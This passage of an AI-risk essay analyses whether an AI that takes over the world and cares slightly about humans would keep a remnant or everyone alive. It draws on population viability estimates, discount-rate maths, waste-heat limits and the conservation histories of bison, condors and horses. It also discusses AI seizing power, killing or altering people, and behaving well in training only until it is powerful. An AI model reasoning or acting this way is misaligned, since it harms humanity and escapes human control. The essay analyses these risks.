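A population that is large enough genetically could still die out by chance. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (Hamilton and Walker, 2025) uses censuses of 228 indigenous societies in Brazil to analyse 1,353 periods of growth or decline. If people's births and deaths were independent, the random swings in a society's growth rate would shrink with the square root of its size. The study found that they shrink only with the fourth root, because neighbours share food, land and epidemics. A community of 400 therefore fluctuates as if it had 20 independent members. Hamilton and Walker conclude that the minimum viable population is roughly the square of the usual estimate, so a group thought safe at 100 might need 10,000.

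That rule applies to estimates based on chance births and deaths, so it would make no sense to square Smith's genetic figure of 40,000, which would give 1.6 billion. The shared fates of these societies came partly from measles and influenza, which a competent AI could keep out of its shelters. It could also house people in several places so that one disaster would not reach them all.

| Estimate | People | What the number is meant to secure |
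|---|---|---|
| Mars colony simulation | 22 | At least ten members, or a quick recovery to ten, for 28 years |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years with strict control of breeding |
| Salotti | 110 | Enough working hours to be self-sufficient on Mars |
| Moore | 150–180 | A starship crew that has its children late |
| 50/500 rule, converted to headcount | 500 and 5,000 | Low inbreeding; ability to adapt |
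| Doubled rule, converted to headcount | 1,000 and 10,000 | The same, with stricter limits |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Five generations, including a catastrophe |

Even the largest of these populations is a tiny fraction of eight billion, so the choice of estimate hardly changes the death toll, though it could determine whether the survivors' descendants last. The 200 people an AI might keep on today's energy would be twice Marin and Beluffi's minimum, but less than half the short-term minimum under the 50/500 rule.

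An AI that cared about the species would also have little reason to stop at the minimum. The estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, and it could insure against the low ones being wrong with almost none of its resources. Suppose it values humanity's survival at a billionth of its resources, and a population's risk of dying out is 100 divided by its size, or one per cent for ten thousand people. If each added person required 100 watts of the Sun's output and nothing else, the AI would keep adding people until it had about 600 million. If sheltering everyone would take an extra month, it would stop at about 7 million. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed risk, and the AI might get the same insurance with fewer resources from frozen embryos. Still, an AI would naturally choose a population of a few thousand only if it were very sure that was enough.

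### A share of the budget, or a preference that always loses

So far V(n) has been a fraction of whatever the AI owns. The commenter who compared humans to five-cent apples was denying that care would take this form. Let x be the resources that go to the AI's main project and y the resources that go to humans. An AI that maximises ln(x) + s·ln(y), with s very small, gives humans a share of about s however rich it becomes. An AI that maximises x + b·y, with b anywhere below one, gives them nothing. Even if it valued resources spent on humans 99 per cent as much as resources spent on its main project, it would still spend all its resources on the project.

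The commenter thought slight care could still protect people if the AI's other desires had steeply diminishing returns or if the AI had a strong taste for variety, but that someone would have to argue for one of these. Greenblatt answered that he was assuming neither. He said that an agent that learned it was far richer than it had thought might keep spending a billionth of its wealth on humans, even though a billionth now bought much more. Or it might only ever have been willing to give up a fixed amount, and so would spend a smaller fraction. He predicted the first.

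Another participant found this hard to believe. People are known to respond to proportions when they should respond to absolute size, and this commenter thought an AI with the same habit would be badly handicapped in everything else it did. Greenblatt replied that an AI could have preferences, perhaps very inhuman ones, about more than the final arrangement of matter. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That seems right, and it is hard to attribute to the same error, since people who would refuse usually know how big a galaxy is.

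Suppose an AI's care for humanity has a fixed absolute size, so that it would give up one star for humanity and no more. Delaying its industry by a thousandth of a second would lose it more than one star, so it would not delay at all, and everyone would die. But a star like the Sun puts out hundreds of trillions of times the energy that today's population needs as food. The same AI could therefore support far more people afterwards than are alive today, if it still had a way of making them. This is a more plausible way for humans to die out and later be recreated than anything in the threshold case, and it doesn't require the AI to value a small population over a large one.

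The peaches commenter also offered a toy model of how a slight preference might have almost no effect in practice. In it, a language model can replace galaxies with various things, including a preserved Earth, and the probability that it picks an option rises exponentially with how much it likes that option. Earth has some chance if replacing a galaxy takes a single step, but a minute one if it takes many steps and the model can change its mind at each of them. With a one-in-ten chance of staying with Earth at each step, a ten-step plan would succeed once in ten billion attempts. On this view, a model's answer to a quick question is a poor guide to what it will eventually build, and so is the survey of preferences in *Utility Engineering*. However, an agent that reconsidered everything at every step would have trouble finishing any long project. Capable agents presumably make plans and stick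 to them, and a plan could include leaving Earth alone.

A later commenter described two more ways in which an AI that really cares about humans could still keep no one. It might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cares about humans, so that the share set aside for humans was smaller than the loss from a few weeks' delay. Or it might consider each block of matter separately, ask what would be best to do with it, and always find something it valued more than humans. In the model, the first case means that V(n) is smaller than F, and the second is the losing preference. If Greenblatt is right about the form that care would take, a patient AI probably keeps nearly everyone. If his critics are right, it keeps no one, apart from any people it makes later.

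### Kindness to weak agents

Evidence about the form of care comes mostly from humans, the only kind of intelligent mind anyone has observed at length. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thought most societies would pay far more than that for all kinds of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

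In a second exchange with Soares, Christiano argued more specifically that people care a little about whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want. People kill cows because it helps them a good deal, he said, and would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He guessed that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the wishes of weak agents. He found it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less of this kindness than humans, the only example available.

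Soares doubted that people are kind in this sense. He said he might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow into something greater and learn the meaning of friendship. He argued that an agent won't spend even a millionth of its resources on something if a similar use of them would be better. He also thought there were far too many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, which would harm all but the most careful wishers. It is also unclear whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

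Christiano replied that most people who want to help someone begin by asking, and try something else if the answer is no. Killing everyone in an attempt to help would be a very peculiar mistake, since people would have said clearly that they didn't want it. This is a strong argument against the AI killing people, because few human preferences are easier to detect than the wish not to die. It is a weaker argument against gentler interference. Soares was partly persuaded that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them to its own taste rather than kill them, and was willing to give this a probability of at least one in a thousand.

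Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much to infer from the single example of humans. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to accidents such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people, and he expects an AI to share hardly any of them. Christiano answered that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look common, and that AIs have causes of their own, since developers train them to imitate kind people and to behave kindly. The counterargument he found most persuasive was that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever and might eventually train the kindness out. He thought this would happen only if kindness was a handicap in training, which a very small amount might well not be.

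One participant in the same discussion suggested that any AI that paid attention to human wishes would notice that people want to stay alive and, failing that, want humanity to outlast them. The commenter added that people often work hard to save an endangered species while doing almost nothing for what its individual members want. This complicates Christiano's argument, because if human behaviour is the best evidence that an AI would care at all, it is also evidence that the AI might care about the species rather than individuals. In the model, keeping a few thousand people alive can satisfy that kind of care.

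Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected that after enough reflection he would stop giving special weight to the beings alive in 2022 over those who could exist instead. An AI that began with some concern for humans might change in the same way, and come to care about an idealised version of them that few people would recognise as human. Greenblatt thought it implausible that people would conclude, on reflection, that existing humans should make way for something better. But if an AI did value new people as much as present ones, it could let everyone now alive die, avoid the whole fixed cost, and make as many replacements as it likes once it is rich, even if it strongly wanted billions of humans to exist.

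The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of concern that applies to people who are already alive. He points out that a utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason as a paperclip-making AI to kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness. He thinks decent people don't reason this way because they give other agents' preferences some weight in their own right and respect certain boundaries around those agents. He imagines a group of law-abiding humans who love paperclips and gradually become rich enough to control most of the universe. They turn nearly all of it into paperclips, but everyone else lives safely, with far more space than people have today. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

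In the model, respect for boundaries acts as a penalty for each person the AI kills. As with a constant value per person, the AI spares everyone or, if the penalty is too low, no one. Creating new people later does not cancel the penalty. An AI with this attitude would therefore be the least likely of all to keep only a few people alive, provided it could reach everyone in time. Carlsmith does not predict that AIs will have this attitude, and he doubts that the human version is natural enough for many kinds of agent to arrive at it independently.

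He also admits that it is often unclear what belongs to whom, and asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory. People have mostly acted as if animals have no such right, and an AI might likewise decide that people have no right to the oceans or sunlight. If it respected only people's bodies, it would have to move all eight billion people into shelters before it wrecked the surface. If it objected only to deliberate killing, it could build its collectors around the Sun and let people freeze.

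## What people have done with species they care about a little

Both sides in the dispute about kindness argue from how people treat animals. Christiano sees human concern for weaker creatures as a reason to expect some from an AI, while others point out that people often save a species and do almost nothing for its members. For a few species, we can check this against population counts from before, during and after their collapse.

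### Horses and mules after the tractor

White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports that American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, and that the animals ate over a fifth of the food they helped to grow. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of how the tractor changed American farming, estimates that feeding them took 93 million acres at the peak in 1915, an area about the size of Montana. Because tractors could do the same work on cheap fuel, they were bound to replace the animals.

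The number of horses and mules on farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, an average fall of about five per cent a year (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). Horses often live for 25 years, so farmers could have achieved much of this by breeding fewer foals. But they also sent many to slaughter. Csorba's yearly figures for federally inspected plants add up to about 3.4 million animals killed for animal food between 1940 and 1958, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

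Horses never came close to dying out, so nobody had to organise a rescue. People who liked riding paid for their own horses, and an industry survey put the American total at about 6.6 million in 2023. Mules had done the same farm work, but few people wanted one for pleasure. HistoryNet gives their number as nearly 6 million in 1925 and 28,000 in 2007, a fall of about 99.5 per cent. Mules are almost always sterile, so each one exists because somebody chose to breed it. Their number is therefore a fairly direct measure of how many people want one.

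Soares is therefore right that horses survived because some people enjoy having them around. But this fondness did little for the workhorses of 1950 and mostly benefited horses born later.

### The American bison

Some 30 to 60 million bison lived in North America in 1800, and fewer than 1,100 were left by 1890, according to estimates in Outdoor Life's *Wild Bison*. Market hunters killed them for their hides. The National Park Service's *History of Bison Management* adds that the US Army wanted to drive Native American tribes off the land by destroying their main food source.

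DelHomme's *Restoring an American Icon* describes how the rescue of the bison began. In the spring of 1886 William Hornaday, a taxidermist at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, went to Montana to collect bison for the museum and found only bones. He returned three months later and killed some of the last wild bison for an exhibit. He also brought a live calf to Washington, but it died within weeks, and he stuffed it and added it to the display. Hornaday later asked future generations to forgive him. By 1887 he had talked to Theodore Roosevelt, the future president, about returning bison to the West, but both men were busy and nothing came of the idea until 1905. This is a fair precedent for Greenblatt's worry that an AI might care slightly about humans and never get round to helping them.

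Congress passed a law against poaching in Yellowstone National Park in 1894, after rangers could find only 20 bison there, according to PBS. The herd still had only 23 in 1902, when the park's managers brought in 18 females and three bulls, according to the National Park Service's *Bison Bellows* (2016). In 1905 Hornaday, Roosevelt and others founded the American Bison Society. A public appeal raised $10,000 to buy breeding stock for a new reserve in Montana, which eventually received 34 animals. If all the money was spent on those 34, each cost about $290, nearly a hundred times the three dollars a hunter could get for a skin.

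The society wanted to save the species but never tried to restore its original numbers. In a 1907 letter quoted in the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Did Theodore Roosevelt Save the Bison?*, Roosevelt wrote that it would be "a real misfortune" to let the species disappear. In 1935, when the United States had about 22,000 bison, the society considered its work done and voted to dissolve. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the original population, even on the lower estimate of 30 million. The same fraction of humanity would be about six million people, and the low point of 1,100 bison would correspond to about 300,000 people.

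Yellowstone's managers were soon killing the bison they had saved. Frequent culls cut the herd from about 1,300 in 1954 to 500 in 1970. Culling stopped in 1969, which let the herd grow to 3,000 by 1990, and more bison began to wander out of the park. Ranchers feared that these bison would infect cattle with brucellosis, a disease that causes miscarriages, and hunters and officials killed about 3,100 bison between 1985 and 2000.

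People still argue over how many bison to tolerate. In May 2026 the US government ordered 940 of them off public land in Montana (Yachnin 2026, *BLM ejects bison from Montana's federal land*). A federal court temporarily blocked the removal in September (Learn 2026, *Judge blocks bison removal from public lands in Montana*). In November, advocacy groups claimed that Yellowstone planned to cull 1,500 (Hansen 2026, *Yellowstone National Park could increase bison removal*). DelHomme puts today's total at 350,000, but only 15,000 roam public land. Private owners hold most of the rest, and many raise them for meat.

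### The California condor

The California condor is North America's largest land bird. Poisoning, shooting, egg collecting and habitat damage all contributed to its decline (Graham, *In the 1980s, California condors went extinct in the wild*, 2026). Only 22 were left in 1982. Government biologists and their partners then began catching them, and by 1987 every surviving condor was in captivity (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *California Condor Recovery*). The captive birds bred well. At the end of 2025 there were 607 condors, 392 of them in the wild (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status*, 2026).

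The rescue is expensive and has no clear end. The Peregrine Fund, a charity that runs the largest breeding programme, has spent $30 million on condors in 30 years and expects recovery to cost another $100 million over the next 30. Its *Greater California Condor Recovery Effort* (2026) lists planned spending of $3.27 million for the 2026 financial year and expected income of only $1.825 million. Wild condors raised 16 chicks in 2025 while 22 birds died, so the wild population would have shrunk if keepers had not released 46 more. Half of the wild deaths with a known cause are from lead poisoning, which condors get by eating ammunition fragments in the remains of animals that hunters have shot. All About Birds' *Soaring in Circles* calls the species doomed "to constant maintenance". Noel Snyder, who led the government's condor programme in the early 1980s, said he did not know whether saving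 the bird was worth the millions spent on it.

Staff track each condor in the Arizona flock and treat birds that have lead poisoning. They might do this out of care for individual birds, but someone who cared only about the species would do the same, because every bird matters to the survival of such a small population. Bison are more informative because they became numerous again, and the park that had once guarded 23 of them started culling them by the hundred.

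### Keeping the cells without the animal

Since the 1970s San Diego's zoo has stored living cells from more than a thousand kinds of animal in a collection called the Frozen Zoo. In 2020 scientists used its cells to clone a Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Central Asia, and a black-footed ferret, an American predator whose population had once fallen to 18. The horse's cells had been frozen for 40 years and the ferret's for 32. The collection also holds cells from the last known po'ouli, a Hawaiian songbird that died in 2004, but nobody knows how to produce a living bird from them.

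Conservationists mostly freeze cells as insurance while they keep trying to save the living animals. Frozen cells are all that remains of the po'ouli. Earlier, Hornaday killed living bison and had them stuffed to keep a record of a species he expected to go extinct. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values its own history and treats humans similarly, preserving their brains "in amber" or recording how their atoms were arranged. Such an AI might not want to bring anyone back to life.

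### Why help came late

| Animals | Earlier number | Low point | Latest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on US farms | Almost 26 million (1920) | Under 3.4 million (1958) | About 6.6 million US horses, on or off farms (2023) |
| US mules alone | Nearly 6 million (1925) | 28,000 (2007) | 28,000 (2007) |
| American bison | 30–60 million (1800) | Fewer than 1,100 (1890) | About 350,000, mostly in private herds |
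| California condor | Unknown | 22 (1982) | 607 (2025) |

Effective help for both the bison and the condor arrived when almost all the animals were gone, and for the bison it largely stopped once the species was secure. This is the same pattern as in the prediction that an AI would keep only a remnant, and people produced it without planning to. If anything, these cases make human care look better than it was, because somebody stepped in. Americans also hunted the passenger pigeon, which had numbered in the billions, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

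Some of the reasons for the delay would not apply to an AI. Hide hunters and the army did most of the killing, while the rescuers were largely naturalists and wealthy sportsmen from the East, who had little control over either. Roosevelt and Hornaday both killed bison and helped save them, but neither could have stopped the slaughter alone. A single AI in control of the world would not need to persuade anyone. If several AIs shared power and only one cared about humans, it might be in much the same position as the naturalists.

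The rescuers also knew very little. Hornaday learned how few bison were left by travelling to Montana and failing to find any. An AI could easily count people and foresee what its factories would do to them. It would presumably know in advance that it would regret the loss, whereas many Americans began to value bison only when the animals became rare.

By the 1950s Yellowstone's managers knew exactly what they were doing and had full control of the herd, but they still killed bison because they thought the park had too many. They really did care about the species, and were satisfied with far fewer bison than the continent had once supported.

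### Protection for individual animals

Animal cruelty laws are good evidence that people also care about individual animals. Britain passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle and horses in 1822, and most countries now have similar laws. But these laws usually regulate suffering rather than killing, so they allow a farmer to slaughter a healthy cow by an approved method. An AI with this kind of concern for humans might still kill everyone, but painlessly.

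Other laws do protect lives. In 1991 Italy banned the killing of stray dogs unless they are dangerous or incurably ill, so local authorities have to house them. American shelters killed well over ten million cats and dogs a year in the early 1970s and now kill fewer than a million, even though Americans own more pets. Cats and dogs were in no danger of dying out, but people came to object to the deaths themselves and, as they became richer, spent more on preventing them.

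The wild horses of the American West may be the best example. A 1971 law protects them from capture and killing by private citizens, but the government removes many from the range to limit their numbers. Congress has repeatedly barred it from killing healthy ones, so it keeps them in corrals and rented pastures. In 2023 it held more than 60,000 horses and donkeys at a cost of over $100 million, about thirty times the Peregrine Fund's annual budget for condors. The government keeps these animals alive because many voters would be upset if it shot them, and the spending does nothing for the survival of the horse as a species.

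The National Park Service sends some of Yellowstone's bison to slaughter, but it acknowledges that many people dislike the practice and adds, "We don't like it either." Since 2019 it has sent some of the captured animals to Native American tribes instead, provided they repeatedly test negative for brucellosis. It would send fewer to slaughter if neighbouring states tolerated more bison, but ranchers want the grass for their cattle.

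These examples suggest that many people hold both kinds of care. They will pay to save individual animals when doing so conflicts with little else they want, and settle for saving the species when it conflicts with a lot. An AI like this would probably keep everyone, since it would face far less conflict than ranchers do. Farm and city animals together ate the produce of more than a quarter of America's cropland, whereas a month's delay would lose a patient AI about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of its resources, a share more than ten billion times smaller.

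People also give more than this to animals they care about only a little. The Peregrine Fund's condor budget is about a ten-millionth of America's national income of roughly $30 trillion. An AI willing to give up the same share of its resources for humanity could delay its expansion by about 500 years. Condor spending goes mainly to saving the species, but an AI giving up that much would not have to choose between saving the human species and saving individual humans.

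### Whether kept humans would be altered

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that an AI would protect humans as conservationists protect wildlife, mainly because they expect it to have strange desires. They add that even an AI with a humanlike wish to preserve nature would probably not treat people well. They concede that conservation may lose out to other goals only because human technology is limited, but argue that most people's wish to preserve nature also depends on what else they value. People campaign for pandas while less attractive animals, such as the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, die out largely unnoticed, and many people would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The decline of the mule fits this argument well, but the frog is a weaker example because Australian researchers had kept frozen tissue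 and announced in 2013 that they had used it to make cloned embryos, which lived for a few days.

People might also alter the species they keep. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with advanced technology would leave this alone, or would give the larvae an anaesthetic or make the flies lay their eggs in plants. The American government went further and eliminated the fly from the country in the twentieth century by releasing huge numbers of sterilised males. An AI might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find screwworms. It could then breed humans who had no music or never felt lonely, or make changes that nobody could predict.

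The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also lists other ways an AI could care about people slightly and badly. It might hold humanity to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but push the changes in a direction of its own. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Or it might put everyone's scanned mind into a simulated world and leave them alone, which could let the first people to master the system make themselves its permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, since they think an AI would most likely not care about humans in any of these ways.

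People have confined animals they care about and selected which ones breed. Conservationists decided to save the bison by rounding up survivors and breeding them in zoos, and Hornaday kept a herd in a 20-acre enclosure in the Bronx. The Fish and Wildlife Service has returned some condors from the wild to captivity "for behavioral reasons". The government castrates many of the wild horses it keeps. Dogs may be the most worrying example, because people love them. Breeders gave pugs flat faces that buyers found endearing, and many pugs now struggle to breathe.

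Christiano's point about asking first applies to humans because, unlike animals, they can say what they want. A bison could not ask to stay out of the zoo, and a pug has no preference about the shape of its face, but most people would refuse to give up their capacity for loneliness. Still, being able to object helps only if the other side gives the objection some weight. The army destroyed Native Americans' food supply even though they could say what they wanted.

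An AI trained on human writing would have learned from a vast number of texts that treat killing or altering people without their consent as a grave wrong, and culling bison as land management. If training left it with even a faint version of human values, it might well give weight to that difference and classify people separately from wildlife. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that the conservation record is a good guide to how such an AI would treat people. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a faint version of human values could easily leave out consent, and that an AI may behave well in training for reasons that no longer apply once it has more power.

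Sparing people would take few resources, but this answers only part of their argument. An AI with plenty of room and food for everyone would be less likely to cull people but no less likely to edit them, because it could remove a trait it disliked from eight billion people as easily as from ten thousand. Whether it would do so depends on whether it respected people's wishes.

### Survival that is worse than death

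In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big*, several people discussed whether humans could hope to be more than pets. One doubted that an AI could meaningfully respect people's property, since nobody could run a society that respected the property of dogs, who would never know when somebody was cheating them. The commenter suggested that people would quickly lose everything they owned and would need a guaranteed income to make the losses bearable. Another thought it was still better to be a happy pet than to be dead.

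Not every kept animal is happy, however. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them after a short life in a crowded shed, and the main American law on humane slaughter does not cover them. The chicken is the most numerous bird on Earth because people want its meat and eggs, and its living conditions are mostly a result of producing them cheaply. Another commenter imagined a similar outcome for humans, in which an AI seems to prefer a world with more happy people but really wants one particular computation that happens in human brains. If it could, it would fill the world with chips that performed that computation without the rest of the person.

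One commenter in the thread objected more to Christiano and Shulman than to Yudkowsky, saying that the two talked about AIs keeping people alive but mentioned s-risks vaguely or not at all. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is the danger of an outcome worse than death, usually on a very large scale. Another commenter had already included a caveat about the Superhappies, aliens in one of Yudkowsky's stories who care about humans and want to rid them of pain whether they agree or not. The first commenter thought this caveat far too mild, since life under the Superhappies sounded no worse than dying. The commenter wanted to correct the comforting suggestion that an AI that cared a little would simply let people live, but did not want to frighten the public and was unsure whether people could cope with the idea of s-risks.

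The warning is reasonable, but nobody in the exchange estimated how likely such outcomes are. They also seem to require an AI that wants something specific from humans or has a distorted idea of what is good for them, and an AI could care slightly without either. If life under an AI were worse than death, though, an AI that kept ten thousand people alive would do less harm than one that kept eight billion alive.

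## Discount rates, haste and the period when most people would die

An AI that took over would start with roughly the economy that humans have now, on the planet where they live, and with nowhere else to put them. If it later owned billions of galaxies, it could keep everyone alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. So if an AI cared slightly about people and most of them died anyway, they would probably die in the first years, either in the takeover itself or in the building boom that followed. How many people the boom killed would depend on how fast the AI's industry grew and how much the AI minded waiting.

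### Why the first years are the most dangerous

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An AI that took over such an economy could speed up its growth enormously by no longer supplying people. After six doublings, the same consumption would be little more than one per cent of output, so the AI would gain far less by stopping it. People would also be in the way at first, because they live around the ports, power lines and flat land that the AI would want to use. Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought that climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a much more important threat than a shell of collectors around the Sun, which would come later.

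For a while, though, the AI would need human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, divides the boom into three stages. In the first, AIs direct human labourers, who might produce about ten times as much as they do today. The second brings fully automatic factories, and the third brings very small machines. Binder also thinks factories might employ more people at first. An AI in the first stage would have a selfish reason to keep its workforce alive, and this would give it time to prepare shelters. The dangerous period begins when robots can build more robots without human help, and ends when everyone has somewhere else to live.

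Humans would take up their largest share of an AI's resources during this period, and some people argue that the AI would reject them for that reason. This would deter only a short-sighted AI that compared the resources humans used with the resources it was gaining at the time.

### What waiting costs an impatient AI

Suppose an AI discounts the future at a yearly rate r, and a delay of T years postpones everything it wants. It then loses this fraction of the total value:

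1 − exp(−rT)

When rT is small, the loss is close to rT. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a month's delay therefore loses the AI about 0.4 per cent.

| Discount rate per year | Time for a reward to lose half its value | Loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Never | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, from galaxies moving out of reach |
| 0.0000012% | 58 million years | One part in a billion |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | One part in a million |
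| 5% | 14 years | 0.4% |
| 50% | 17 months | 4% |

Greenblatt thinks that slight care would not be enough if a month's delay lost the AI much more than a millionth of the value at stake. A discount rate well above 0.0012 per cent a year would have this effect. At 0.0012 per cent, the AI would still care half as much about something 58,000 years away as about the same thing today, which is extraordinarily patient by human standards. If it would give up only a billionth of the value at stake for humans, the limit would be a thousand times lower.

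Discounting also changes what the AI wants. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, and at a discount rate of 0.0012 per cent a year, its stars would lose all but a ten-trillionth of their value before a probe could arrive. At 5 per cent, almost nothing more than a few centuries in the future would matter. The AI would then care mainly about the Solar System and a few nearby stars, and the size of the reachable universe would give it no reason to be generous.

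As Greenblatt notes, an AI could behave like this without being impatient in the usual sense. For example, an AI that faced a 5 per cent chance of losing everything each year until it spread beyond Earth would have as much reason to hurry as one that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year.

Greenblatt also answers the worry about impatience by arguing that an impatient AI would gain less from taking over, especially if much of the value had been lost by the time it finished, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans instead. This works well for very impatient AIs. If a takeover took five years, an AI with a discount rate of 50 per cent would lose 92 per cent of the value by waiting. But at 5 per cent it would lose only 22 per cent, and at 0.0012 per cent almost nothing. So across a very wide range of rates, including a human-like rate of a few per cent, an AI would be too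 impatient for slight care to protect anyone but patient enough to want to take over.

Some evidence exists about how patient present language models are, but it is hard to interpret. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a test in which a model chooses for a user between $100 now and a different sum one month to five years later, and estimates the yearly interest rate that best fits the model's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used similar choices between small, early payments and larger, later ones. Most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not discount the future consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, and its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices tend to.

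A hyperbolic discounter values a reward t years away at 1/(1 + kt) of what it would be worth now, where k is a constant, so its discount rate falls as the reward gets more distant. If a galaxy will take a billion years to reach, a further month's delay reduces its value by only about one part in 12 billion, for any ordinary value of k. Such an AI would also care far more about the galaxies than about the Solar System, because there are so many of them. It would therefore be nearly as willing to wait as a patient AI, and slight care could still be enough for it to spare most people. However, a model's choices about a user's money over five years are very weak evidence of what a future AI would want over a billion years.

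### How soon Earth would overheat

According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts. Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat. The warming from that heat is negligible today, but would not be if energy use kept doubling.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how hot a planet gets when industry adds heat to what it already absorbs from its star. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If industry releases Q watts, their formula gives a warming in degrees of

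288 × [(1 + Q / 1.2 × 10¹⁷)^(1/4) − 1]

They take three danger levels from earlier research, which correspond to the following amounts of heat.

| Warming | What would happen | Heat released (watts) | Doublings from present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Biodiversity might collapse worldwide | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas become too hot for humans and most other mammals | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 10 |
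| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its water | 8.7 × 10¹⁶ | 12 |

The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out changes that heat would cause in the atmosphere. The amount of warming also depends on the energy source. Fusion plants, or power beamed down from space, would add all their energy as new heat, while solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. Covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C, but people would have run out of land well before then.

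Estimates of how fast an automated economy would grow fall into two groups. The slower ones start from existing factories. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used American government data on what 402 industries buy from each other, and found that an economy without human workers could double roughly every year using 2017 production methods. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Forethought compared what American manufacturers produce each year with the value of their buildings and machines, and estimated a similar doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

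The faster estimates draw on biology. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Forethought treats a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit for machines that can rebuild a whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. But it also argues, based on the income robots could earn, that their numbers might double in months. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

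I would put more weight on the slower estimates for the first few doublings, since they rest on data about real industries. They are a poor guide to later doublings. Binder assumes no new technology, and says this assumption would fail within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumbered human ones. Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become easier to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

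Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Ten doublings then take a little over five years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. The first three take three years, but the tenth, eleventh and twelfth, which raise warming from 6°C to 42°C, together take less than five months. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) gives a much later date, with growth reaching a thermodynamic limit about 26 years after someone invents artificial superintelligence. That would fit an economy whose energy use doubled every two or three years.

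### Building shelters for eight billion people

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how fast an AI could build shelters, so any schedule is guesswork. Suppose it starts with room for 10,000 people and doubles this every month. It would have room for 10 million people after ten months, 1.3 billion after 17, and all eight billion after about 20.

A patient AI that stopped all other growth for those 20 months would lose about a third of a billionth of its resources, so it would accept the delay if it valued saving people at even a billionth of its resources. An AI with a discount rate of 5 per cent would lose about 8 per cent, so it would have to care about people a great deal to accept the same delay. An AI that could scan everyone's brain first might avoid most of the wait.

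But it would not have to stop immediately, because its energy use could double about ten times before the warming reached 12°C. The next table shows how many people would have shelter by then, and how long the AI would have to pause to house the rest.

| Time for industry to double | Time until 12°C | Places ready | Pause needed for everyone | Loss to a patient AI | Loss at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
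| One week | 10 weeks | 50,000 | 18 months | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7% |
| Two weeks | 20 weeks | 240,000 | 15 months | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6% |
| One month | 10 months | 10 million | 10 months | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% |
| Two months | 20 months | Everyone | None | None | None |
| One year | 10 years | Everyone | None | None | None |

On this schedule, everyone survives unless industry doubles in much less than two months and the AI refuses to pause, in which case only a remnant survives. For everyone to survive without a pause, shelter places have to double about twice as fast as energy use. If both double at the same rate, about 10 million people survive, whether each doubling takes a week or a year, because energy use reaches the heat limit after ten doublings and the shelters need twenty to hold everyone.

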